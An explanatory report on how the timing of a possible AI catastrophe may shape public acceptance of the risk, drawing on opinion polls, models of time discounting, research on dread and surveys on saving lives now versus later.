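# How the timing of a harm affects public acceptance of catastrophic AI risk

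## What it means to accept a risk, and the different ways a harm can be distant

Public acceptance of catastrophic AI risk is the willingness of ordinary people to let AI development go ahead even though it might kill or permanently disempower most of humanity. People often give less weight to an outcome the further off it is, so the date of a possible catastrophe may change what they will accept. Suppose a pollster tells one group of respondents that a proposed AI system has a 1% chance of killing most people, and that the deaths would occur in three years. Another group reads the same text with "forty years" in place of "three years". The pollster then asks both groups whether the developer should build the system.

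If more people say yes in the forty-year group, distance in time has made the risk more acceptable to them. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison for an AI catastrophe. Researchers have given participants different AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability), and many more studies have examined delayed harms from other causes. How well this research applies to the 1% system depends on what the researchers asked and which date they varied.

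In this report, catastrophic AI risk means the possibility that AI kills most people or leaves humanity permanently unable to direct its own future. This is close to the wording in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey that asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other surveys use much broader definitions. GovAI's *Appendix B*, the questionnaire for a survey of American adults, defines a "global risk" as an event that could have a significant negative impact on at least 10% of the world's population, which would include a severe enough recession.

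Risk analysts commonly describe a risk by a scenario, its probability and its consequences. *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) lists this as one of several possible descriptions. If "most people" means five billion, a 1% chance that they die is an expected loss of 50 million lives, whether the deaths would come in three years or in forty. Someone who judged only by expected deaths would give both versions of the question the same answer.

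### Probability, worry, policy and acceptance

Risk acceptance means agreeing that an activity may go ahead at a stated probability of a stated harm. Most surveys about AI catastrophe instead measure perceived probability (how likely a person thinks the harm is), worry (how much the prospect troubles them) or support for a policy such as a pause. The four are related, but people's answers on one don't always match their answers on another, though people who write about polls often treat them as interchangeable.

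In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain (2026) discusses the poll in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. That title goes too far, since a voter can dread extinction and still rank the cost of living higher. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey that measured concern directly that September, 73% of American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The two polls covered different populations in different months, but the difference in questions probably explains much of the gap between 6% and 73%.

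Laboratory work gives a reason to expect that worry does not closely follow probability. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argue in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that people both evaluate a risk and react to it emotionally, and that the two responses have different causes. They describe an experiment in which people named the most they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. To avoid losing $20, people would pay $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, they would pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, so the possibility of a shock affected the amount more than its probability did. An AI catastrophe is presumably more like the shock than the loss of $20. If so, survey respondents who had a 1% chance in mind would report almost as much worry as those who had a 10% chance in mind.

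People may also see a substantial risk without supporting a policy to reduce it. A Politico poll of 2,064 US adults in September 2026, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, while 48% wanted development paused. At least 15% of the sample therefore saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. They may accept the risk, or they may think a pause would fail or give China the lead. A question about policy support cannot distinguish between these reasons.

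The heads of AI companies are an extreme case. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of an AI catastrophe, often called p(doom), at roughly 10–25% while their companies kept building AI. The Express Tribune reports that all three have also called for slower development. So a person can see a high risk of catastrophe, support a slowdown and still keep building.

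Questions about acceptance have to specify more than the others, including both a benefit and a level of risk. The Council of Europe, in one of several definitions quoted in Fraunhofer's *Risk Acceptance*, defines acceptance as the willingness to live with a risk "in order to secure certain benefits". A question about accepting a risk of extinction from AI therefore has to say what the system is for. It also has to give the risk as a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one developer for never saying how much risk it would accept, which it should ideally have expressed as a probability and a severity. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks what maximum probability of doom a hypothetical social planner would tolerate in return for faster growth.

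Public surveys come close to measuring whether people accept a specific risk. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans whether they agreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits, 49.5% disagreed. That is a judgment about going ahead, but the question didn't specify a harm or its probability. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) is a better model, though it concerns a far milder hazard. Respondents read a scenario about AI in legal disputes, rated how severe and how plausible the risks were, and separately rated whether they accepted them, so the researchers could test what predicts acceptance.

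A respondent could believe that the 1% system carries the same 1% risk whether the harm would come in three years or in forty. She might be frightened at three years and hardly think about it at forty. The later date may lower her support for an immediate pause, because nothing seems urgent, or raise it, because forty years is long enough to write a treaty. She may also refuse the system at both dates because she thinks no company should gamble with most of humanity at 1-in-100 odds. Surveys would then find that the later date greatly reduced her worry but did not change her acceptance.

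The opposite mistake is also possible. Another respondent reads "1% in forty years", decides that somebody will have fixed the problem by then, and answers as if the chance were 0.1%. He accepts the forty-year system and rejects the three-year one. He seems to care less about later deaths, but he actually thinks they are less likely. The researcher can't tell these two explanations apart without also asking what probability he had in mind.

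### Arrival time, lag of harm and time window

"In forty years" is itself ambiguous. Arrival time runs from now until developers deploy a technology and its benefits begin. The lag of harm runs from deployment until the harm occurs. If a pollster asks about the 1% system at the start of 2027, a catastrophe in 2067 could come about in quite different ways:

| Scenario | Deployment | Catastrophe, if it happens | Arrival time | Lag of harm |
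| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built now, fails soon | 2027 | 2030 | under a year | 3 years |
| Built now, fails late | 2027 | 2067 | under a year | 40 years |
| Built late, fails soon | 2064 | 2067 | 37 years | 3 years |

The last two rows put the deaths in the same year, but a respondent could reasonably accept one and reject the other. A system that comes into use now provides four decades of medicines and cheap labour before it fails. If developers don't build it until 2064, people wait 37 years for those benefits and have them for only three, but safety researchers have those 37 years to work on the system before anyone switches it on. If an experimenter writes only "in forty years", each respondent has to decide which row is meant.

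Everyday claims about AI mix up these kinds of distance. "AGI by 2030" is a claim about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Strictly, it covers only when the ability will exist, since a company might hold a system back, and it gives no date for any harm. "Harm twenty years after deployment" gives a lag but no calendar date.

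"Extinction by 2100" specifies a time window, and the catastrophe could happen at any point in it. Widening the window raises the probability without moving the expected harm further away. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% in each decade, provided humanity has survived until then. Asked about the next ten years, she should say 1%. Asked about the period from 2027 to the end of 2100, which is 7.4 decades, she should say 1 − 0.99^7.4, or about 7%. A reader who compared the two answers might think she expected the danger to come late, even though she thinks the risk is the same in each decade.

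Time windows vary widely between surveys. The Politico question asked about AI "eventually" destroying humanity, with no time limit. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) had respondents set a slider for extinction "in the next decade or two". The survey of AI researchers gave each participant one of three wordings, only one of which had a time limit (100 years). Even forecasts that look alike may not be comparable. AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a version with no time limit. As of March 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus also gave 5%, but for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

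### Why delay could push either way

The simplest prediction is that distance makes a risk easier to accept. People give less weight to a harm the further it is in the future. If they discount hyperbolically, meaning that their yearly discount rate falls as the delay grows, much of that drop in weight comes early. Fear also fades with distance. Loewenstein and colleagues review an experiment in which people waited 1, 3 or 12 minutes for an electric shock. The longer the wait, the lower their heart rate, skin response and self-reported anxiety.

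They also describe a study that comes closer to acceptance. Students could earn $1 by agreeing to tell a joke in front of their class a week later. Nine agreed and 49 refused. When the time came, six of the nine backed out, and none of the 49 changed their minds. Most of those who had accepted the risk a week ahead would not accept it when it was immediate. The sample is tiny, and embarrassment in a classroom is very different from extinction. The students were also deciding only for themselves, whereas somebody who approves an AI system imposes the risk on everyone.

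Delay may also raise acceptance, apart from any effect of impatience or fear, because it leaves time to fix the problem. Engineers may find the fault, or governments may learn to shut the system down. This lowers the probability of the harm, so it should matter less when the survey sets that probability at 1% and respondents believe it. According to construal level theory, people also tend to think about distant things more abstractly, which might add to the effect by making them focus more on the technology's promise than on the practical obstacles.

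Other evidence suggests the opposite, that a long delay is part of what makes a hazard seem sinister. When psychologists asked people to rate many hazards, the ratings varied mostly along two dimensions. Loewenstein and colleagues describe one as dread, which covers perceived lack of control and catastrophic potential, and the other as the risk of the unknown, which covers hazards that seem unobservable, new, or "delayed in producing harmful impacts". An AI system that fails forty years after deployment would give no warning for decades, and by then hospitals and power grids might depend on it, making it hard to turn off. A harm that appeared after three years would at least come while the people responsible were still around.

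These ratings do not establish that delay itself lowers acceptance, because they describe how people perceive hazards, and slow hazards differ from fast ones in many ways besides timing. They do suggest considering the arrival time and the lag separately. The argument from repair is strongest when the arrival time is long, since repairs can be made before anyone is exposed, while the argument from hiddenness applies when the lag is long. An experiment that changed both together could find no overall effect because the two effects cancelled out.

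### Some statistical terms

In a randomised survey experiment, researchers assign respondents to groups at random, show each group a different text and compare the answers. In GovAI's survey, for example, every respondent was equally likely to be placed in each group. Random assignment spreads age, politics and existing fears about AI roughly evenly across the groups, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the text.

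*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard before and after it, with no comparison group. Any change in their answers could therefore reflect the arguments on stage, the mood of the room or a guess at what the organisers hoped to hear. The audience's median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment was already about 50% beforehand, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers. The study attributes this gap partly to the kind of people who choose to attend.

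An effect size measures how big a difference is. Researchers often calculate it by subtracting one group's average from the other's and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, plausibility ratings on a five-point scale averaged 3.68, with a standard deviation of 1.09. If a change of wording raised such ratings by 0.22 points, the effect would be 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call small. A random person from the higher-scoring group would then outscore a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For a yes-or-no question, a rise from 40% to 50% answering yes is also an effect size of about 0.2.

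A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Among healthy adults in Hong Kong, *Comparison of Different Risk Perception Measures in Predicting Seasonal Influenza Vaccination* found r = 0.64 between judging flu likely and feeling at risk of it. Squaring r gives the proportion of variation the two measures share, here about 41%. The overlap is large, but many people still think they will probably catch flu and do not feel at risk, or the reverse.

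A correlation alone does not show which quantity drives the other. Loewenstein and colleagues asked students to imagine sitting in a taxi with a drunk driver, five miles from their destination. The more students thought their worry would exceed the average student's, the more likely they tended to think they were, compared with the average student, to get out (r = 0.58). Worry may have made them more inclined to get out, or they may have decided to get out first and then reported a level of worry to match.

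## Exponential and hyperbolic discounting of a future catastrophe

Suppose a technology brings a benefit worth 10 on the day developers deploy it and an expected harm worth 30 some years later. The units are arbitrary, and the 30 could stand for a 1% chance of a loss worth 3,000. Someone who gives later outcomes full weight will reject this technology, but someone who discounts them may accept it if the harm comes late enough. Her answer also depends on her discounting formula and on how far away deployment is.

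### Three discounting formulas

Exponential discounting takes the same percentage off an outcome's weight for every year of delay:

V = A/(1 + r)^D

V is the value a person puts on the outcome today, A is the value it would have if it came immediately, D is the delay in years and r is the person's yearly discount rate. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the model in 1937, and said in the same article that it was "completely arbitrary" to assume anyone behaves this way. Economists adopted it almost at once. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) attributes this largely to the model's simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

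The simple hyperbolic formula came out of experiments with birds. Ainslie recounts that when birds could peck for grain in more than one place, and the grain came after a delay, their relative pecking rates were in inverse proportion to the delays. That suggested a value of A/D, which becomes infinite when there is no delay. Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur proposed a version in the 1980s that avoids the problem:

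V = A/(1 + kD)

V, A and D mean the same as before, and k sets how steeply the person discounts. With k at 0.25 a year, the value used from here on, the first year of delay reduces an outcome's weight by 20%, while the twenty-first reduces the remaining weight by only 4%.

Beta-delta discounting is a simpler way to get a similar pattern:

V = A if the outcome comes now, and V = βδ^D × A if it comes later

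β (beta) is a number below 1 that applies once to everything that is not happening now. δ (delta) is the fraction of its weight that an outcome keeps for each year of delay. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to study how much one generation cares about the next. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it in 1997 to savers who want to restrict their own future choices, and it has been popular with economists ever since.

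### Why arrival time and lag have different effects

On deployment day, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 values the benefit at 10 and a harm that arrives L years later at 30/(1 + 0.25L). The discounted harm falls below 10 once the lag exceeds 8 years. With a 10-year lag, she weighs a benefit of 10 against a harm of 8.6 and accepts the deployment.

If she is asked about the same technology 20 years before deployment, she rejects it. The benefit is then 20 years away and is worth 10/6, or 1.7, while the harm is 30 years away and counts for 30/8.5, or 3.5. On deployment day, the ten years between benefit and harm reduce the harm's weight by 71%, because they are the next ten years of her life and she discounts the near future steeply. Twenty years before deployment, the same ten years reduce it by only 29%.

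In general, if deployment is T years away, she requires a lag of more than 8 + 2T years, so each extra year before deployment adds two years to the required lag. She accepts the version with a 10-year lag only if deployment is less than a year away.

An exponential discounter never reverses in this way. Moving the technology 20 years into the future divides the benefit and the harm by the same number, (1 + r)^20, so whichever was larger stays larger. The table compares the formulas for a harm that comes 10 years after deployment. At a rate of 14.7%, the exponential discounter also needs an 8-year lag, and the beta-delta values (β = 0.5, δ = 0.95) give nearly the same lag.

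| Formula | Benefit and harm on deployment day | Benefit and harm seen 20 years ahead | Lag needed on deployment day | Lag needed 20 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 10 and 7.6: accept | 0.64 and 0.49: accept | 8 years | 8 years |
| Hyperbolic | 10 and 8.6: accept | 1.7 and 3.5: reject | 8 years | 48 years |
| Beta-delta | 10 and 9.0: accept | 1.8 and 3.2: reject | 7.9 years | 21.4 years |

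So a longer lag raises acceptance under all three formulas, while a longer arrival time makes no difference to the exponential discounter and can lead the other two to reject the technology. The claim that hyperbolic discounting makes people accept distant risks is true only of the lag. People who make this claim about AI are often thinking of a distant arrival, for which the formula predicts less acceptance.

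Suppose the possible loss is worth 3,000. By the same arithmetic, the hyperbolic discounter would accept a risk of up to 1.2% on deployment day if the lag is 10 years, and up to 3.7% if it is 40 years. If asked 20 years before deployment, she would accept no more than 0.5% for the 10-year lag.

How strongly she objects depends on how far away deployment is. Her net loss from the version with a 10-year lag is largest, at about 2.1 units, when deployment is ten years away. When deployment is 40 years away, the loss is only 1.3 units, because she cares little about either the benefit or the harm that far ahead. A pollster who asked how strongly she opposed the technology would find weaker opposition at 40 years than at ten and might conclude that she was starting to accept it, although she would answer no to a yes-or-no question in both cases.

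Fear may counteract the effect of hyperbolic discounting. The students who agreed to tell a joke in class for a dollar and backed out a week later presumably expected the dollar and the embarrassment at about the same time. All three formulas discount both equally, so none predicts a change of mind, and fear is the better explanation. As deployment approaches, growing fear should lower acceptance while hyperbolic discounting raises it.

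The economist R. H. Strotz recognised in the 1950s that any discounting other than exponential makes plans inconsistent over time, and that a person who expects to change her mind has a reason to bind herself. Someone who in 2027 opposes a system planned for 2047, but knows she will favour it by then, might back a treaty that is hard to leave. If she doesn't foresee the change, she will oppose the system in 2027 and accept it in 2047. Frederick and colleagues think most people fall somewhere between full foresight and none, though they found little behavioural evidence on the question.

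### How well the formulas describe real choices

Most of the evidence for falling discount rates comes from choices about modest sums of money. Frederick and colleagues describe a study in which Richard Thaler asked people how much they would need later to match $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply average yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Other experiments found preference reversals, in which a person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 now to $110 tomorrow. Researchers usually ask for both choices on the same day, so these results don't show whether people change their minds as time passes. This limitation matters less for a poll on AI, which would also ask about different dates on a single day.

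The evidence is much weaker for delays of years, the delays that matter here. When Frederick and colleagues compared estimates across many studies, those with longer horizons found lower discount rates. But among studies with horizons longer than a year, the correlation was almost exactly zero. This comparison is crude, since the studies also differed in many other ways, but it fits beta-delta discounting better than the simple hyperbola. It would mean that people distinguish a system due now from one due in five years, but treat five years and 20 years much alike. The 48-year lag in the table would then be far too long, and the beta-delta figure of 21 years would be a better guess.

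Daniel Read raised a different doubt by measuring discounting over 24 months as a whole and over each of its three eight-month parts. People discounted more in total when he asked about the parts separately, and their rate was about the same in each part. An apparent fall in the discount rate may therefore come from the length of the interval in the question. A pollster who writes "deployed in 20 years, with the harm ten years after that" also divides one delay into two, which might by itself change the answers.

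### Losses and dread

The example so far uses the same k for the benefit and the harm, but people probably discount the two differently. Researchers generally find that people discount losses less than gains, a pattern called the sign effect. Thaler asked people to imagine a traffic ticket and say how much they would pay if they could pay later. Their answers implied much lower discount rates than answers about comparable gains. In many of the studies that Frederick and colleagues review, a substantial share of participants would rather take a loss at once than postpone it.

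Suppose the hyperbolic discounter keeps k = 0.25 for the benefit but uses k = 0.1 for the harm. On deployment day, she now accepts only if the lag exceeds 20 years, rather than 8. The sign effect can also make an exponential discounter reverse her choice. If she discounts benefits at 14.7% a year and harms at 12%, she accepts a 10-year lag on deployment day, when the benefit is worth 10 and the harm 9.7. She rejects the same lag 20 years before deployment, when the benefit is worth 0.64 and the harm 1.00, because she discounts the benefit faster. Exponential discounting rules out such reversals only if the same rate applies to benefits and harms.

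Some people want a bad event to happen sooner. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now to avoid a non-lethal electric shock at various dates. They would pay slightly more to avoid a shock in three days than an immediate one, and substantially more to avoid one in a year or in ten years. The same students discounted losses of $4 and $1,000 in the usual way. In a follow-up, he asked 37 people how much they would charge, paid immediately, to clean 100 hamster cages. They wanted an average of $30 to do it within a week and $37 to do it a year later.

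Loewenstein attributes this to dread. Waiting for something unpleasant is itself unpleasant, so a delay adds discomfort even as it reduces the weight people give to the event. In his model, people most want to get a harm over with when it is brief and easy to imagine.

Later work supports the idea but shows that people differ widely. Harris (2012), in *Feelings of dread and intertemporal choice*, ran five studies. Most participants preferred to postpone losses of money and property. For pain, embarrassment and social rejection, some delayed the experience as long as they could, and many chose to have it immediately. Their timing preferences for these experiences were unrelated to those for rewards, which is another reason to doubt that a single k can describe how people discount both the benefit and the harm of a technology.

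Hardisty and Weber (2020) found in *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread*, across three main studies and twelve supplementary ones, that people want good things now more than they want to delay bad ones. Thinking about a future treat is pleasant but waiting for it is irritating, so the two roughly cancel, whereas thinking about a future harm and waiting for it are both unpleasant. If this applies to technologies, people would resent a delay to a technology's benefits more than they would welcome an equal delay to its harms.

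University of Bath's *New research reveals how dread shapes decision making* reports that, in survey data on nearly 14,000 people in the UK from 1991 to 2024, dread of a financial loss affected people more than six times as strongly as the pleasure of looking forward to an equal gain. In the research article, *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, people with a bigger imbalance also avoided risk more and were more impatient, which the researchers attribute to a wish to spend less time thinking about what might go wrong. Such people should find a long lag before a catastrophe hard to accept, if they feel about catastrophes as they do about their finances.

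### Do these findings apply to death and extinction?

The sign effect could well apply to extinction, but data on traffic tickets can't be used to estimate its size there, and researchers have to measure discount rates for lives separately. People also discount large sums less than small ones. In Thaler's data, the yearly rate was 139% for $15 and 29% for $3,000. If that trend continued all the way to extinction, people would discount it very little, and even a long delay would hardly make the risk more acceptable. But that is a huge extrapolation from $3,000. Respondents also may not treat extinction as a loss. Those who picture billions of deaths probably would, but those who picture the good centuries that never happen may discount them like any other delayed gain.

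The wish to get a bad event over with should not extend to a fatal catastrophe. A person who dies now instead of in ten years loses those ten years of life, which is not true of someone who takes an electric shock now instead of later. Loewenstein predicted that people will always put off harms with prolonged or permanent effects, such as the loss of a leg. "Always" is slightly too strong, because his equations allow a person to prefer a permanent harm now to the same harm a little later if it is vivid enough to outweigh how quickly her dread fades with distance in time. But the model counts only the harm and the dread of it, and omits the years of life lost to an earlier death.

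Dread could also matter because people experience it throughout the lag. On deployment day the hyperbolic discounter accepted the 10-year lag by a margin of 1.4 units. Suppose that living under the threat causes her some loss each year, which she discounts like everything else. A loss of 0.31 units a year, about 3% of the benefit, would eliminate that margin. A longer lag would then make the catastrophe count for less but add more years of dread.

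It is unclear whether people would feel such dread about a 1% risk, because Loewenstein told his participants that every outcome was certain to happen. The experiment in *Risk as Feelings* on paying to avoid a possible shock suggests a 1% chance can be enough. But people can escape dread by not thinking about its cause, as Loewenstein suspects young people do with old age. The voters who thought extinction from AI was likely but left AI off their list of top issues may be doing the same.

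### Doubt that the later outcome will happen

Delayed outcomes are also less certain than immediate ones, and this can produce choices that look hyperbolic in people who are perfectly patient. Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin (2011), in *Viewing the future through a warped lens*, give the weight on an outcome D years away as:

w(s^D) × ρ^D

Here s is the chance that an expected outcome does not fall through in a given year, so s^D is the chance that it does not fall through in D years. The yearly factor ρ (rho) represents pure time preference, the lower weight a person gives an outcome only because it is later. The function w turns a probability into the weight the person gives it.

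If w leaves probabilities as they are, the formula reduces to (sρ)^D, which is exponential discounting at a higher rate, so doubt alone does not produce hyperbolic discounting. It appears when people also distort probabilities in a common way, reacting much more strongly to a drop from 100% to 80% than to a drop from 10% to 8%, although both are cuts of a fifth. The first year of delay therefore takes a lot of weight off a harm, because it makes a certain harm merely likely, while the twenty-first year takes off much less, because the harm was already doubtful.

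Someone with no pure time preference might think any future outcome has a 5% chance each year of falling through. If she distorts probabilities about as much as the average participant in the team's experiment, she weights them by roughly w(p) = e^(−√(−ln p)). For simplicity, the 30 here is a harm that will follow 25 years after deployment unless something prevents it. On deployment day, she weighs a benefit of 10 against a harm weighted to 9.7 and accepts. Twenty years earlier, she weighs 3.6 against 6.6 and rejects. If she took probabilities at face value, she would accept at both dates.

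Epper and colleagues tested for this link with 112 students in Zurich. They used the students' choices between lotteries and sure sums to measure how each student distorted probabilities. The students also chose between 60 Swiss francs the next day and larger sums two or four months later. Among the 89 whose discount rates fell within the range the experiment could measure, about 54% had a falling rate, 29% a constant one and 17% a rising one. Students who distorted probabilities more had rates that fell faster. Age, sex, income and scores on a short reasoning test made no significant difference.

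This is a correlation, and the researchers accept that some third trait could produce both habits. Probability distortion and the students' other measured traits together explained only about 17% of the variation in how fast discount rates fell. The experimenters also issued official vouchers for every delayed payment to remove doubt, so the students had little uncertainty to distort. Doubt about what an AI system will do decades from now would be far greater.

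Doubt about whether a harm will happen would probably reduce its weight less for a catastrophe that people already consider unlikely. Under the same weighting function, a 5% doubt per year over 25 years reduces the weight of an otherwise certain harm by 68%, but that of a harm with a 1% chance by only 24%. If a respondent reads "1% in forty years" and treats it as 0.1%, the probability falls by 90% but the weight he gives the harm falls by only 38%. If this account is right, the hope that somebody will fix the problem in time should raise acceptance less than a calculation of expected deaths would suggest. The function is a guess at such low probabilities, though, because the Zurich lotteries were about winning small sums at odds between 5% and 95%.

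People may also make hyperbolic choices because they find delayed payoffs hard to evaluate and make mistakes. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* reports experiments in which the hyperbolic pattern was stronger among people who chose inconsistently or felt unsure of their answers. Making the problems more complex strengthened it further. Nearly the same pattern appeared in tasks that needed similar calculations but involved no delay. A question about a 1% chance of extinction ten years after the deployment of a system that is 20 years away is surely harder than any of these problems. Some respondents who accept the risk at one date and reject it at another may not have worked out what they think.

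## How people weigh deaths now against deaths later

Choices about money are a poor guide to how people discount deaths, so economists have also asked people to choose between saving lives at different dates. The best-known figures come from *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, for which Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone in 1990 and 1991. In a summary of the work, Resources for the Future, the research institute where two of them were fellows, explained that they did the survey because the US Environmental Protection Agency discounted the future costs of its rules but counted every life saved equally, whatever the year. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned the agency's asbestos rules partly because of this mismatch.

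In one version of the survey, interviewers told people that pollution would kill 100 Americans this year and 200 in 25 years unless the government acted. The government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes. Programme A would save 100 lives now, and Programme B would save 200 lives in 25 years. 68% of people chose A. The interviewers then raised the number of lives saved later for people who had chosen A, lowered it for people who had chosen B, and asked again. They asked other households about delays of 5, 10, 50 or 100 years.

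The median respondent treated six lives in 25 years as equal to one life today, which implies a discount rate of about 7.4% a year. For a delay of 100 years, the figure was 44 lives (45 in the article's abstract), which implies a rate of about 3.9% a year.

If people discounted at a constant 7.4% a year, the number of future lives they considered equal to one life today would multiply by six every 25 years and reach 6^4, or 1,296, after 100 years. The simple hyperbola from the previous section, V = A/(1 + kD), also gives six lives at 25 years if k is 0.2, but only 1 + 0.2 × 100, or 21, at 100 years.

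| Delay | Later lives equal to one life now (median) | Implied yearly rate | Hyperbola with k = 0.2 | Constant 7.4% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 2.3 | 18% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 3 | 12% | 3 | 2 |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% | 6 | 6 |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.9% | 11 | 36 |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.9% | 21 | 1,296 |

The hyperbola fits the medians up to 50 years almost exactly, even though they come from three separate surveys (one national, one in Maryland and one around Washington, D.C.). It fits less well for money, where studies with horizons beyond a year showed no further fall in the discount rate. Christine Poulos and Dale Whittington also found that people in six less developed countries did not discount life-saving programmes at a constant yearly rate.

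At 100 years the hyperbola gives less than half the observed number. Perhaps people feel differently about a century because almost everyone they know will be dead by then. But the 100-year median is also sensitive to a small number of responses. When the choice was between 100 lives now and 7,000 in 100 years, 47% of respondents chose the 100. If about 3% more had done so, the median would have been above 70.

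These numbers would greatly affect answers to the pollster's question about an AI system with a 1% chance of killing most people. Someone with k = 0.2 gives deaths in three years 63% of the weight of deaths today, and deaths in forty years 11%. If she would accept a risk of at most 1% from a system that fails after three years, she would accept up to 5.6% from one that fails after forty, provided the benefits begin at once in both cases. This assumes that she discounts the deaths of most of humanity as she would those of 100 pollution victims. It also assumes that people chose Programme A because they care less about later deaths, but many of them gave other reasons.

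### People who always chose the present

Many respondents chose to save lives now however many later lives the interviewers offered. Given a choice between saving 100 lives now and 4,000 in 25 years, 38% chose the 100. *Discounting Human Lives* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1991), an early report on the first two surveys, reports that the share choosing the present in the Washington area stayed at about 44% as the number of lives saved in 50 years rose from 1,000 to 15,000. Even when the delay was only ten years, 12% of people in the national survey said that no number of later lives would change their minds.

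Calculating a discount rate makes little sense for someone who refuses every trade, and the reasons people gave suggest that many were not discounting at all. In Maryland, those who chose the present twice picked a reason from a list, and 47% picked the statement that later lives would be saved some other way. In the Washington survey, those who always chose the present explained why in their own words: 31% mentioned technological progress, 32% said one should live day by day, and 15% said the future was uncertain. Only about 7% said the life they saved might be their own or a relative's.

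Nearly half of this Washington group doubted that the later programme was necessary or would work. Less than a third said that one should live day by day, which sounds much more like pure time preference. The interviewers had told everyone that the later deaths would happen without a programme, but a large group didn't accept this. The respondent who treated "1% in forty years" as 0.1% likewise didn't accept the stated risk.

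Cropper and colleagues recalculated the average discount rates after excluding people who expected someone to save the later lives anyway. The rate fell from about 8% to 6.5% for a 25-year delay, and from about 3% to 2.7% for a 100-year delay. At 2.7%, one life now is still worth about 15 in a century. This correction is probably too small, because the researchers asked for reasons only from people who never switched to the later programme. Someone who switched at 2,000 lives may have required that many because they also expected someone to save the later lives anyway.

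About 10% of respondents chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives, most often because they felt a moral responsibility to future generations. A median doesn't show this spread of opinion, and the average discount rate could be 7.4% even if hardly anyone discounts at that rate.

Self-interest seems to have played a modest part. In the national survey, 40% of people said they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families, but Cropper and colleagues found that these people were not significantly more likely to choose to save lives now. However, for delays of 25 years or more, each extra decade of age added about 0.7 percentage points to the yearly discount rate, and having children under 18 at home added about 1.5 points. The researchers suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are still children.

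Over five years, the median discount rate for lives was close to the rate for money, at about 17% and 20% respectively. People who always took $10,000 immediately over a larger sum later also discounted lives more. *Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) distinguishes giving less weight to one's own future from giving less weight to other people who will live later. Comparing the rates for money and lives mixes the two, since an impatient person can believe that present and future generations matter equally. The order of the questions may also have blurred the distinction, because respondents who answered about money first had discount rates for lives about a quarter higher than those who answered about lives first.

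### Asking the question in other ways

In a study published in 2003, Shane Frederick tested how much such results depend on how the question is asked. He used seven procedures to ask 401 registered voters and students about saving lives now or later. The discount rates varied enormously between procedures, and under many of them respondents showed no preference for the present generation.

He suspected that the usual choice between two programmes encourages discounting. A respondent asked to choose between saving 100 lives now and 200 later may infer that a reasonable person would need extra lives to choose the later programme, because otherwise the question would be pointless. The choice also draws attention to the gap between the two dates and to what might happen in the meantime.

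In a matching question, respondents state how many lives saved later would be as good as a given number saved now. This removes any hint from a number supplied in the question, and Frederick found lower discount rates with matching than with choice. But people find it hard to come up with a number themselves. When the question is about money, they often just multiply today's amount by the number of years. Anyone who did this with lives would appear to be discounting hyperbolically without having thought about how much later lives matter.

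People answering rating questions usually judge one outcome at a time, which makes its date less conspicuous. George Loewenstein showed this effect with $100 restaurant vouchers. Students who could use the voucher immediately valued it about as much as other students who had to wait six months. But when he asked directly about changing the date, students offered $10 to get the voucher six months earlier and demanded $23 to get it six months later. If a pollster mentions three years to one group and forty to another, no one compares the two dates, so she should expect a smaller effect than Cropper and colleagues found.

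When lives are spread over several years, respondents start to care about the pattern. Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020), in *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, had 101 students rate three ways of saving 24 lives: all this year, all in two years' time, or eight in each of three years. Someone who discounts the future should rate saving all 24 now highest. If the 24 people are going to die instead, she should prefer all the deaths to come in the final year. The students tended to prefer eight a year. Guyse and colleagues did not find the sign effect, by which people discount losses less than gains, so it may not carry over from money to lives. However, the sample was small and the sequences lasted only three years.

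*Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes Frederick's fairness question as a choice between saving 300 lives in the respondent's own generation and saving 100 in each of three generations: the respondent's own, their children's and their grandchildren's. Eighty percent of respondents chose the equal split. If people simply added up discounted lives, even the slightest discounting should have led them to save all 300 in their own generation.

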